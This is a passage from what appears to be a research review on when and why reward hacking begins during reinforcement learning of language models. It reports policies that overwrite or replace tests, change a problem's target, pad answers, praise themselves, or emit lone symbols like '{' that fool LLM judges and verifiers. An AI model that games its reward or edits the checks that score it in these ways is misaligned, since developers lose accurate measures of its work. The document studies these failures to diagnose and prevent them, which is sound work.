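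Recent experiments with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt, come closer to separating gaps from evaluator errors. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 percent.

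Both judges applied the same criteria, so a missing criterion can't explain why they diverged, though it could have contributed to the decline. Almost all of the training judge's mistakes favoured the policy. Late in training, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

Yang and colleagues then randomly left out some of the reward's criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earned points every time. On science questions, leaving out about half the criteria reduced the fall after the peak from 21.5 to 16.4 points. The runs with and without this change all peaked near step 200, however, so the timing of onset alone would not have revealed the improvement.

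Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same model with the same medical rubrics and settings, changing only the judge. A panel of three stronger models checked the results.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
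| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench | peaked at 0.293 at step 200 | still rising at the end, 0.316 |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 |

With the weaker judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. Changing the judge removed the peak, so evaluator errors probably caused it, although each condition was run only once. Yang and colleagues saw a peak near step 240 with the same judge and rubrics from the same collection, so onset may be fairly repeatable when the evaluator and the task stay the same. Here, though, it would point to the evaluator rather than to an exploitable gap.

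The rubrics had a gap that the stronger judge did not close. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2 percent of the weight went to including something, and only 8.6 percent to being correct or avoiding a fault.

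This gap did considerable harm without producing a peak on HealthBench, probably because HealthBench has a similar bias, with 76.1 percent of its weight on things an answer should contain. Whether a gap shows up as drift depends on whether the measure of true reward includes what the proxy leaves out. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the rise and fall on the chart came from the evaluator, and the gap did not show up there.

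### A smooth curve made of jumps

A series of small blind spots could also look like drift. Suppose a judge has 20 of them, each affecting a different 5 percent of prompts. Exploitation of each one goes from rare to dominant within 20 steps, and a new one starts being exploited every 20 steps. The overall share of hacked answers then climbs steadily from 0 to 100 percent over 400 steps, even though the answers to each prompt change abruptly.

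Even spacing of this kind is plausible. If the log-odds of a hack grow at a constant rate, a hack that starts out ten times rarer is delayed by a fixed number of steps. Hacks that exploit different blind spots, with base rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, would therefore become dominant at nearly equal intervals.

If a policy exploited different kinds of error in turn, the mix of errors should change during training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion in 36.0 percent of cases, treated something unstated as stated in 34.6 percent, and accepted a merely related point in 29.4 percent. These proportions barely changed during training, so the policy probably did not exploit a few large blind spots one after another. But each category covers many different criteria, so the proportions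 would be just as stable if the policy exploited many small blind spots in turn within each category.

Tracking individual prompts could settle the question. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints of models about the size of GPT-2. It classifies each of 1,920 changes by whether the proxy score and an outside judge's score rose or fell, and counts a change as reward hacking if the proxy score rose while the judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 training settings, this pattern appeared in individual prompts but never in the averages.

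The setting with the most reward hacking used PPO without a KL penalty. In 136 of its 256 changes, at least one of the two scores stayed the same. The rest divided as follows:

| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy rose | 26 | 37 |
| Proxy fell | 30 | 27 |

If both scores had moved at random, each cell would contain about 30, and the actual counts are well within the range expected by chance. The judge scored each answer only once, and no runs were repeated with different seeds. In the averaged scores, Abahana found four transitions with reward hacking, but ignoring changes of less than 0.1 points eliminates all four. The method could reveal jumps beneath a smooth curve, but these data don't establish any.

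Gaps don't always lead to gradual drift either. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve, because the reward had no rule limiting a response to one final answer. With two reward models trained to check individual steps in a response, the scores reached full marks within 50 to 100 training steps. With a third, trained to judge only final outcomes, progress looked normal until training step 400 and then collapsed suddenly. The onset of hacking varied with the reward model, even though the missing rule was the same.

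## Late exploitation and evaluator blind spots

The sudden collapse at step 400 in *ScalePRM* is the pattern associated with evaluator blind spots. A judge that gives full marks to a lone "{" does no harm until the policy produces one, and the training curve looks healthy until then. An exploit can take a long time to appear because the output is rare or too difficult for the policy at first.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) documents a blind spot that nobody had planted. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. A fixed rule checked each answer, and a second model, the verifier, could accept answers that the rule rejected. Fine-tuning the verifier raised its average precision on a static test from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. For about 450 training iterations, the training reward stayed close to an independent reward from GPT-4o. Then the training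 reward surged, and towards the end of the run the GPT-4o reward fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long runs of gibberish.

The original verifier should have been about as easy to exploit as the fine-tuned one. On 471 test problems, it accepted gibberish more often (20.8 versus 10.6 percent) and empty symbols slightly less often (23.6 versus 29.5 percent). Yet the policy never exploited it. The paper's hypothesis is that the policy was not strong enough to do so.

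### Which blind spot a policy finds first

A later experiment points to a different explanation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine two numbers: a pattern's base rate, which they call its propensity, and its false-positive rate, which is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Together with the number of rollouts they give the pattern's exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × propensity × false-positive rate

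With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 4 percent of outputs and fools the judge 60 percent of the time earns a reward in about 6 rollouts per step.

Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems against seven judges and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, from "{" to bare assertions that the answer is correct. The original model produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them, and control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model beforehand on data in which each pattern replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, rotating these shares between seeds.

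Hacking took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking patterns by false-positive rate alone would have correctly predicted the first to spread in 6 of these runs, and ranking by propensity alone in 2. The onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and by onset the first patterns to spread had appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses.

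This is good evidence that a policy exploits a blind spot late when it rarely produces outputs in that blind spot. The winners collected rewards at up to 2.6 times their initial exposure. With an initial exposure of 0.03, reaching 234 rewarded responses would take about 3,000 steps even at that multiple, though this extrapolates far beyond the data. The experiment also covers only one small policy, whose propensities the researchers raised artificially.

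The inference from onset to flaw is weaker. At best, an engineer can infer the exposure from the onset step. A pattern with a propensity of 4 percent and a false-positive rate of 15 percent has the same exposure as one with a propensity of 1 percent and a false-positive rate of 60 percent, so the engineer could not tell a mild error about common outputs from a severe error about rare ones.

Exposure also helps explain why the more accurate verifier was the one that failed. Lyu and colleagues tested the original and fine-tuned verifiers on hard problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 percent, compared with 13 and 37 percent for the original. Policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier with all three seeds and the original with only one. Both tests used the same starting policies, so a weak policy cannot explain this difference. *From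 Accuracy to Robustness* had averaged its test results over many strings of each type, which probably hid the large difference for the string that the policy used.

### When honest progress closes a blind spot

A blind spot doesn't simply wait for the policy to find it. Under GRPO, a worthless pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts the pattern at rate f and the policy's answers overall at rate q, the pattern's expected advantage is

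(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a pattern that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time, this is +1.0 when q is 20 percent, a typical value for the hard problems in the experiment, and −0.1 when q is 65 percent, a typical value for the easy ones. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, and even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 failed to spread on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

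If a policy learns the task quickly, exploiting the blind spot can therefore stop offering a reward advantage before the policy has sampled the pattern often enough to learn it. In such a run, a policy that hasn't yet discovered the error probably never will, unless the judge accepts the pattern nearly every time.

The threshold also rises once a first hack has spread. When most answers in a group use the same trick, the average acceptance rate approaches that trick's rate, so another pattern can gain only if the judge accepts it even more often. In three runs with only two planted patterns, Lyu and colleagues saw a second hack replace the first 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first appeared. An engineer who first looks at the outputs late in training may find the second hack and date the wrong flaw.

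Fixing one blind spot can also expose the next. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern the model had exploited before. The model then exploited another pattern, and the onset came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

### Blind spots that policies exploit early

If a policy already often produces the output that the evaluator overrates, or something close to it, exploitation can start early. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a blind spot in an LLM judge that was discovered when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On one set of questions, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted these two openers 69 and 67 percent of the time. A model that ordinarily starts its solutions with such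 phrases only has to stop early to exploit the error. The paper does not give the training step at which this began. An engineer could easily blame the sharp fall in length on a badly weighted length penalty.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) give an approximate onset time. They trained models to explain the decisions of access-control programs, for which a computer can work out exactly which facts determined each decision. One deliberately weakened verifier checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient, so citing irrelevant ones carried no penalty. Within the first third of the 150 training steps, models trained with this verifier were citing more facts than those in any other run. By the end, the proxy reward had reached 0.94, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The models already cited about four to six facts per explanation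 early in training, so they did not have to discover how to pad the list. The verifier's weakness could also count as an exploitable gap, because the score has no term for irrelevant facts.

### Eight planted biases

The widest comparison of blind spots at a fixed strength is in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In its test environment, CHERRL, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, served both as the clean judge and as the judge that awards the 0.5 bonus. Each run had one planted feature of four possible types:

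- lexical: particular words, such as "empower" in one dataset and a "feel free" closing in the other
- tone: blessings and other warm closing phrases
- format: a rigid three-part structure
- self-praise: remarks on how well the answer meets the request

The researchers tried each type on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on the medical questions of HealthBench. The table gives the onset steps and an odds ratio the researchers use to explain them.

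| Planted feature | Onset on VerInstruct | Odds ratio | Onset on HealthBench | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | none | | 68 | 1.02 |
| Lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Format | 301 | 0.86 | none | |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |

All eight runs had the same bonus, starting model, algorithm and kind of flaw. Even so, onset ranged from step 68 to step 478 in six runs, and the other two had no onset. The standard deviation of the six onsets is about 190 steps, close to the wide scatter of 200 steps in the earlier Bayes example. With the typical times from that example, an engineer would attribute three of CHERRL's six blind spots to gaps.

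Onset timing seems to reflect the particular feature more than the kind of flaw. The onset of self-praise differed by no more than 18 steps between the two datasets, and that of the lexical features by no more than 25. But tone, which had the earliest onset of any feature on HealthBench, never took hold on VerInstruct. The researchers suggest that warm closings are too rare in instruction-following tasks, and three-part structures too rare in medical answers, for the model to find them in the usual training time.

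The self-praise hack began latest and lowered scores the most on both an instruction-following test and HealthBench. After training on VerInstruct, the model without a planted bias scored 33.3 on the separate instruction-following test, the lexical and format runs both scored 27.3, and the self-praise run scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the unbiased run scored 47.4, the lexical run 44.4, the tone run 43.2 and the self-praise run 36.1.

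### Does the feature accompany good answers?

CHERRL's explanation for the spread of onsets is that a policy finds a feature sooner if the feature tends to accompany successful answers. Let B mean that an answer has the planted feature and T that its clean score is above 0.5. The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers:

odds ratio = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

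If 10 percent of successful answers and 20 percent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.1 / 0.9) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.44. A ratio below 1 means the feature is less common in good answers, so training for quality works against it and the bonus has to overcome that pressure. If the ratio is above 1, training for quality can reinforce the feature too. The researchers computed the ratios from the first 60 steps, before any onset.

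In the table, runs with lower ratios tend to have later onsets, as predicted. The order matches the prediction exactly within each dataset, and the rank correlation over all six runs is −0.83. A correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The six runs are also not fully independent, because they include only four types of feature, with self-praise last on both datasets.

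The proposed mechanism looks too weak to explain the size of the differences. Suppose clean scores are either 0 or 1 and half of the answers without the feature succeed. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35 percent of answers with self-praise succeed, so self-praise lowers the average clean reward by about 0.15, and the 0.5 bonus gives it a net lead of 0.35. A feature with a ratio of 1.09 has a net lead of 0.52. In the two-behaviour model, that feature spreads about 1.5 times as fast as self-praise if both start out equally common. The actual onsets on VerInstruct, 478 and 116, differ by a factor of about four.

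Different base rates could explain much of the rest. The target words on VerInstruct already appeared in some answers before the hack became common, and a chat model may well end medical answers with "feel free" without being rewarded for it. Unprompted self-praise is probably much rarer. An odds ratio doesn't show how common a feature is, so a fair test would have to compare features with similar base rates.

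### Changing the size of the bonus

The researchers repeated two of the settings with a smaller and a larger bonus. They also computed each odds ratio over the first 30 steps as well as the first 60.

| Bonus | Onset, lexical (HealthBench) | Onset, format (VerInstruct) | 60-step odds ratio, lexical / format | 30-step odds ratio, lexical / format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 316 | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
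| 0.5 | 91 | 301 | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 1.01 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 262 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.81 / 1.07 |

The figures don't support their conclusion that low ratios go with late onsets at every bonus size. The lexical feature's onset was at least 183 steps earlier than the format feature's each time, so if they were right, it would always have the higher ratio. With the 60-step ratios it does only at a bonus of 0.5, and with the 30-step ratios it never does.

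The ratios are imprecise. For the format run with a bonus of 0.5, the ratio is 0.86 or 1.01 depending on the window. Four of the six ratios in the main comparison lie between 0.86 and 1.09, so their order means little. The best-supported finding is that self-praise had a clearly lower ratio and took hold late on both datasets.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the lexical onset forward by about half, from step 133 to step 70. The two-behaviour model would predict a 70 percent reduction if the net lead had grown in proportion to the bonus. The format onset moved by only 17 percent, and the onset rule may have caused even that. If the researchers kept the minimum threshold for the reward gap at 0.08, about 27 percent of outputs had to have the feature to reach it with a bonus of 0.3, but only 8 percent with a bonus of 1.0.

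A direct count of the format feature supports this suspicion. The share of answers with the feature reached 20 percent at step 171, 171 or 169 for the three bonus sizes, and 30 percent at step 311, 311 or 312. The timing barely changed even though the largest bonus was more than three times the smallest. The researchers take this as a sign that the feature's difficulty limits its growth. Ordinary training might also have made answers more structured, with little help from the bonus. Counting three-part answers in the unbiased run would help separate these explanations.

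### Rare outputs and difficult outputs

To test how hard each feature was to produce, the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each one 300 times. It succeeded every time with the lexical feature, 99 percent of the time with tone, 95 percent with self-praise and 66 percent with format. In five of the six hacked runs, the hack surged within 100 steps of its onset. The exception was the run with the format feature, which the untrained model had also produced least reliably.

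This plausibly explains slow growth after the onset, although it rests on one slow run, but it does not explain the onset itself. Self-praise was easy for the model, yet its onset came last, more than 150 steps after that of format. The model could praise itself on request from the start but rarely had reason to. The latest onsets in CHERRL therefore come from blind spots that a weak policy could have exploited immediately, so a late onset is not evidence that the policy first had to become more capable.

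### Sudden drops in more capable agents

The idea that a flaw stays harmless until an agent is capable enough to exploit it owes much to experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the flaws into three kinds. Misweighted proxies include the right goals in the wrong proportions, proxies with ontological errors measure a goal by the wrong quantity, and proxies with scope errors measure it in too small an area.

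| Kind of misspecification | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to merge onto a busy road. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. The many cars on the main road kept their speed, so the average speed rose, but the average journey became longer because of the stopped cars. Pan and colleagues call such a switch in behaviour a phase transition.

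These sudden drops are plotted against model size, not training time. Each point on the curve is a separately trained agent, so the drop shows that larger networks learned a different strategy, but not when in training they adopted it. Other experiments varied how finely an agent could control its actions or how accurate its observations were.

The only published curve that varies the number of training steps comes from Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly. The true reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued. This appears to be the same proxy that did no harm when the researchers varied model size, so a flaw's effect across model sizes is a poor guide to its effect over the course of training.

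None of the nine proxies used a learned judge. In this report's terms, the misweighted proxies are misscaled rewards, and most of the others are exploitable gaps. Sudden drops occurred with both types. The one decline over training time came from a misscaled reward, although premise 1 associates misscaled rewards with immediate collapse.

### A wrong direction that shows only late

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) offers a geometric explanation for why a flaw present from the first step may not do visible harm until much later. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. The expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. The combinations of frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it.

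If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a policy inside the solid that moves straight along the proxy direction also raises the true reward. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face to keep raising the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

A small example has two quantities, useful content (between 0 and 1) and padding (between 0 and 3). The proxy is content plus padding. The true reward is twice the content minus the padding, so the proxy gives padding the wrong sign. Training starts with both at zero and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

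| Content | Padding | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Padding does harm from the start. Without it, the policy would have a true reward of 2 instead of 1 at full content. Growth in content hides this harm until there is no more content to add. After that, only padding can grow, and the true reward falls. The reward is misscaled to the point of having a reversed sign, yet the true reward declines only late.

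A turn can make the true reward start to fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are 72 and 45 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy rises no faster per unit of distance after a turn than before it, and they argue from this that a decline in the true reward becomes more likely the further optimisation goes.

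They tested how common such declines are in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. But they varied the strength of a regularisation term and found the best policy at each strength, so the results relate the decline to how hard the policy optimises the proxy and don't show at which training step it would begin.

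The same geometry yields a stopping rule. If an engineer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the example, the gain drops from 1.41 to 1 at the turn, and the threshold is 1.34, so the rule stops training at the peak. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it stopped too early, losing between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a bound on the error in advance, which an engineer diagnosing an unknown flaw doesn't have.

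The position of the peak depends on more than the rewards. If the limit on useful content in the example were 2 instead of 1, the policy would move twice as far before the true reward began to fall, even with both rewards unchanged.

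## How the same flaw produces different onset times

Premise 2 requires the differences in onset between flaws to be large compared with the variation from other causes. An engineer can test this directly by keeping the reward, and so its flaw, fixed while changing the seed, the training settings, the problems or the starting model. If these changes shift the onset as much as changing the flaw would, the engineer can't infer the flaw from the step at which hacking begins.

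### A simulator for onset times

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs for SimHack, with more than 19.3 million rollouts from Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The 33 training recipes varied in the choice and order of problems, the rollouts per problem, the learning rate and the KL penalty. The policy could overwrite the tests in 305 runs, which covered 31 recipes. The other 20 runs used the check that accepts any program that passes the printed examples, with only one recipe per model size. The data are therefore of little use for comparing the two flaws, but they are very useful for studying how much the onset of one flaw can vary.

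Because real runs are expensive, the researchers built a simulator to predict the onset for recipes that nobody has run yet. It ignores the network's parameters and tracks three probabilities for each problem: a correct solution, a hack, or anything else. It works as follows:

1. The researchers sample the starting model many times on each problem (1,024 times for test overwriting) to estimate the three probabilities.
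2. At each simulated step, the simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws outcomes at random from their current probabilities.
3. It scores the outcomes and computes an advantage for each, much as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.
5. It repeats this until the end of the run. A hundred simulated runs give a distribution of onset times.

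The update rule is the part that the simulator has to learn from real runs. For each problem, it stores the log-odds of a correct solution and of a hack, both relative to "anything else", and the amount Δ by which training has shifted each of them. Apart from some smoothing, one update changes Δ by

learning rate × (A × Δ + b)

Here b is a direct push, and A strengthens or weakens the shift that has already built up. Both depend on the sampled outcomes. For b, each problem i has a learned vector uᵢ for the influence it sends out and each problem j has a learned vector vⱼ for the influence it receives, with separate vectors for hacks and correct solutions. The push on problem j is

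bⱼ = vⱼ · average of (advantage × uᵢ)

where the average covers the sampled hacks and correct solutions. If vⱼ and uᵢ point in similar directions, rewarding a hack on problem i makes hacks on problem j more likely. A has the same form with its own vectors. Fitting the simulator means finding the vectors that make the recorded outcomes of the real runs most probable.

Suppose the starting model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, hacks it 1 percent of the time and fails otherwise. If updates on other problems raise the log-odds of hacking this one by 2, its hack rate rises to 6.9 percent without any new rollouts on it.

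In these runs, the hack has to spread from one problem to others. The overwriting task has 992 problems and a step normally uses 16 of them, so each problem comes up about once every 62 steps. A policy that hacks in half its rollouts by step 100 has seen most problems only once or twice.

### Two runs of one recipe

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random problem order. They then predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each.

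To see how well real runs predict one another, they repeatedly split the ten runs of each recipe into two sets of five and used the median of one set to predict the median of the other. These predictions were off by 23.5 percent on average, while the simulator's were off by 11.3 percent. Without the low-learning-rate recipe, whose errors of zero probably come from runs with no onset, the averages rise to 26.9 and 12.9 percent.

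| Recipe | Error of five real runs | Simulator's error | Implied standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order 1 | 17% | 13% | 28% |
| Random order 2 | 28% | 14% | 46% |
| Hack-prone problems first | 27% | 8% | 45% |
| Hack-prone problems last | 45% | 18% | 74% |
| Easy problems first | 9% | 10% | 15% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 40% | 19% | 67% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 22% | 8% | 37% |

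The last column is a rough estimate of the standard deviation of onset between seeds, as a percentage of the typical onset. If onsets follow a bell curve, the medians of two sets of five differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, so the estimate is the first error divided by 0.6. It averages about 45 percent over the seven recipes. At that level, the onsets of two runs that differ only in their seed are, on average, about half the typical onset apart.

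This is a serious problem for premise 2. A standard deviation of 45 percent is about 67 steps for a typical onset of 150 steps, and about 180 steps for one of 400. In the earlier Bayes example, timing separated those two onsets almost perfectly when the scatter was 30 steps, but only weakly when it was 200.

The simulator's lead over real runs calls for some caution, partly because its median comes from 100 simulated runs, while the estimate from real runs uses a much smaller sample. Under the same bell-curve assumption, even a perfect forecast would miss the median of five held-out runs by about 19 percent on average. An error of 12.9 percent therefore probably reflects some luck, or scatter that does not follow a bell curve.

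An engineer also has to assume a particular flaw before using the simulator. The simulator learns how one loophole spreads through one pool of problems, so an engineer comparing three possible flaws would need reference runs for each.

### Base rate, rollouts and problem order

In the simple formulas for amplification, a hack that starts out more common takes over sooner. Deng and colleagues found exceptions, in which a policy that hacked more often before training took considerably longer to reach a hack rate of one half than one that hacked less.

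Part of the explanation may be that base rates also count failed attempts, so a policy can have a high base rate while producing few hacks that training would reinforce. Averages also hide differences between behaviours. In the runs with printed examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first. Programs with hard-coded answers started out much rarer but eventually became dominant.

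Hacks on some problems also seem to spread more than hacks on others. Deng and colleagues used the fitted simulator to rank problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one raises hacking elsewhere. The top problem is to count the ways to colour a grid. One sampled program returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Two policies with the same average base rate could therefore have different onsets if their hacks occur on different problems.

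Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 brought the onset forward. Deng and colleagues attribute this to faster discovery of rare hacks. GRPO's normalisation adds a second reason. If one of n rollouts hacks and all the others fail equally, the hack's advantage is √(n − 1). A hack with a small base rate p appears in a group with probability of about np, and the update averages over n rollouts, so the expected push towards hacking is about

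np × √(n − 1) / n = p√(n − 1)

This is 3.9p for 16 rollouts and 7.9p for 64. On problems the model never solves honestly, quadrupling the rollouts therefore doubles the average speed at which a rare hack starts to spread.

The order of training problems can affect onset time even when the problems stay the same. Training on easy problems first is common practice, but in SimHack it led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come later, when few correct solutions compete with a hack the policy has already found.

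They also designed new orders by hand and used the simulator to select four of them for real training. With the same flawed reward, hacking began 96.6 percent later on average under these four than under four ordinary orders: random, easy problems first, hack-prone problems first and hack-prone problems last. A delay of that size would move an onset from step 150 to about step 295. The advantage over a random order alone may be smaller, because the comparison group includes the unfavourable easy-first order.

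### Easier problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) changed the difficulty of the problems instead of their order. They trained Qwen3-4B with the test-overwriting loophole on three equal-sized problem sets, which the model initially solved 20, 38 and 49 percent of the time. They counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct solutions.

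Without any monitor, hacking began in all ten seeds on the hardest set but in only six of ten on the easiest. With so few seeds, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. The delay is stronger evidence, because hacking began about 70 steps later on average on the easiest set, which would be very unlikely by chance. If that average leaves out the seeds where hacking didn't begin, it understates the effect.

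Wong and colleagues extended all ten runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps to test whether the other four needed more time. Each run's hacking rate barely changed, so doubling the training time did not produce late onsets. The same flawed reward led to hacking with some seeds and apparently stable honest behaviour with others.

As with blind spots on easy problems, a hack gets a smaller advantage when honest answers often succeed. At the starting success rates, and assuming every program compiles, the same formula gives a rare hack that always gets full marks an advantage of about 2.0 on the hardest set, 1.3 on the middle one and 1.0 on the easiest.

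This doesn't contradict SimHack's result for easy-first ordering. Replacing hard problems with easy ones makes honest success more common overall, whereas moving the easy problems to the start makes it rarer later in the run.

Wu and Tang tested the role of honest success more directly, using the two small models that had stopped rewriting the tests and later resumed. They capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models resumed rewriting the tests, although the score for each output stayed the same. With easier problems and no cap, Phi-4-mini never resumed, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of those problems, still did.

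### Hacks in earlier training data

Developers often fine-tune a model on another model's solutions before reinforcement learning begins. If some of those solutions are hacks, they can raise the base rate of hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a numbers game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, so it can get full marks by changing either the problem or the test.

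Only two of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked.

After fine-tuning on this data, several models that had previously stayed honest began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct provides the clearest comparison:

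| Training before reinforcement learning | Behaviour during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No extra fine-tuning | did not learn to hack |
| Fine-tuning with 1.2% hacks | hacked in over 96% of answers in the final evaluation |
| The same fine-tuning with the hacks removed | stayed near zero throughout |

All three versions faced the same loophole and the same reward. The version with contaminated data also began with a hacking rate near zero, so a quick check before reinforcement learning could have missed the difference.

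In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. All three models began hacking latest when the share was 5 percent. The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20 percent after fine-tuning on the large data set, which had nearly 200 hacks, but reached about 80 percent after fine-tuning on the small one with only 100. The two data sets also differed in size, so that comparison is less controlled.

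Fine-tuning also determined which hack appeared. The contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test with one that accepts everything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and set the target to 175. Both models exploited permission to edit the files that determined their score, but an engineer reading only the outputs might infer two different flaws.

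Contamination doesn't have the same effect on every model. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the data with 1.2 percent hacks.

### Fast and slow model families

The models that learned to hack slowly in EleutherAI's experiments were mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In one example run, the gap between scores on the exploitable and secure tests grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable tests missed, so deliberate hacking may have grown even more slowly.

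EleutherAI then used supervised fine-tuning to compare Qwen3 with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models. It trained the models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of cases and Qwen less than 5 percent. EleutherAI suspects this difference is connected to Qwen's slow progress in reinforcement learning, but the experiment did not measure how quickly GPT-OSS learns to hack with that kind of training.

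Qwen3 is not slow to hack in every environment. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B attempted or completed a hack in only 0.09 percent of rollouts before training, yet every unmonitored run hacked within roughly 80 to 100 steps. In that environment, one exploit worked on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's problems required many different ones.

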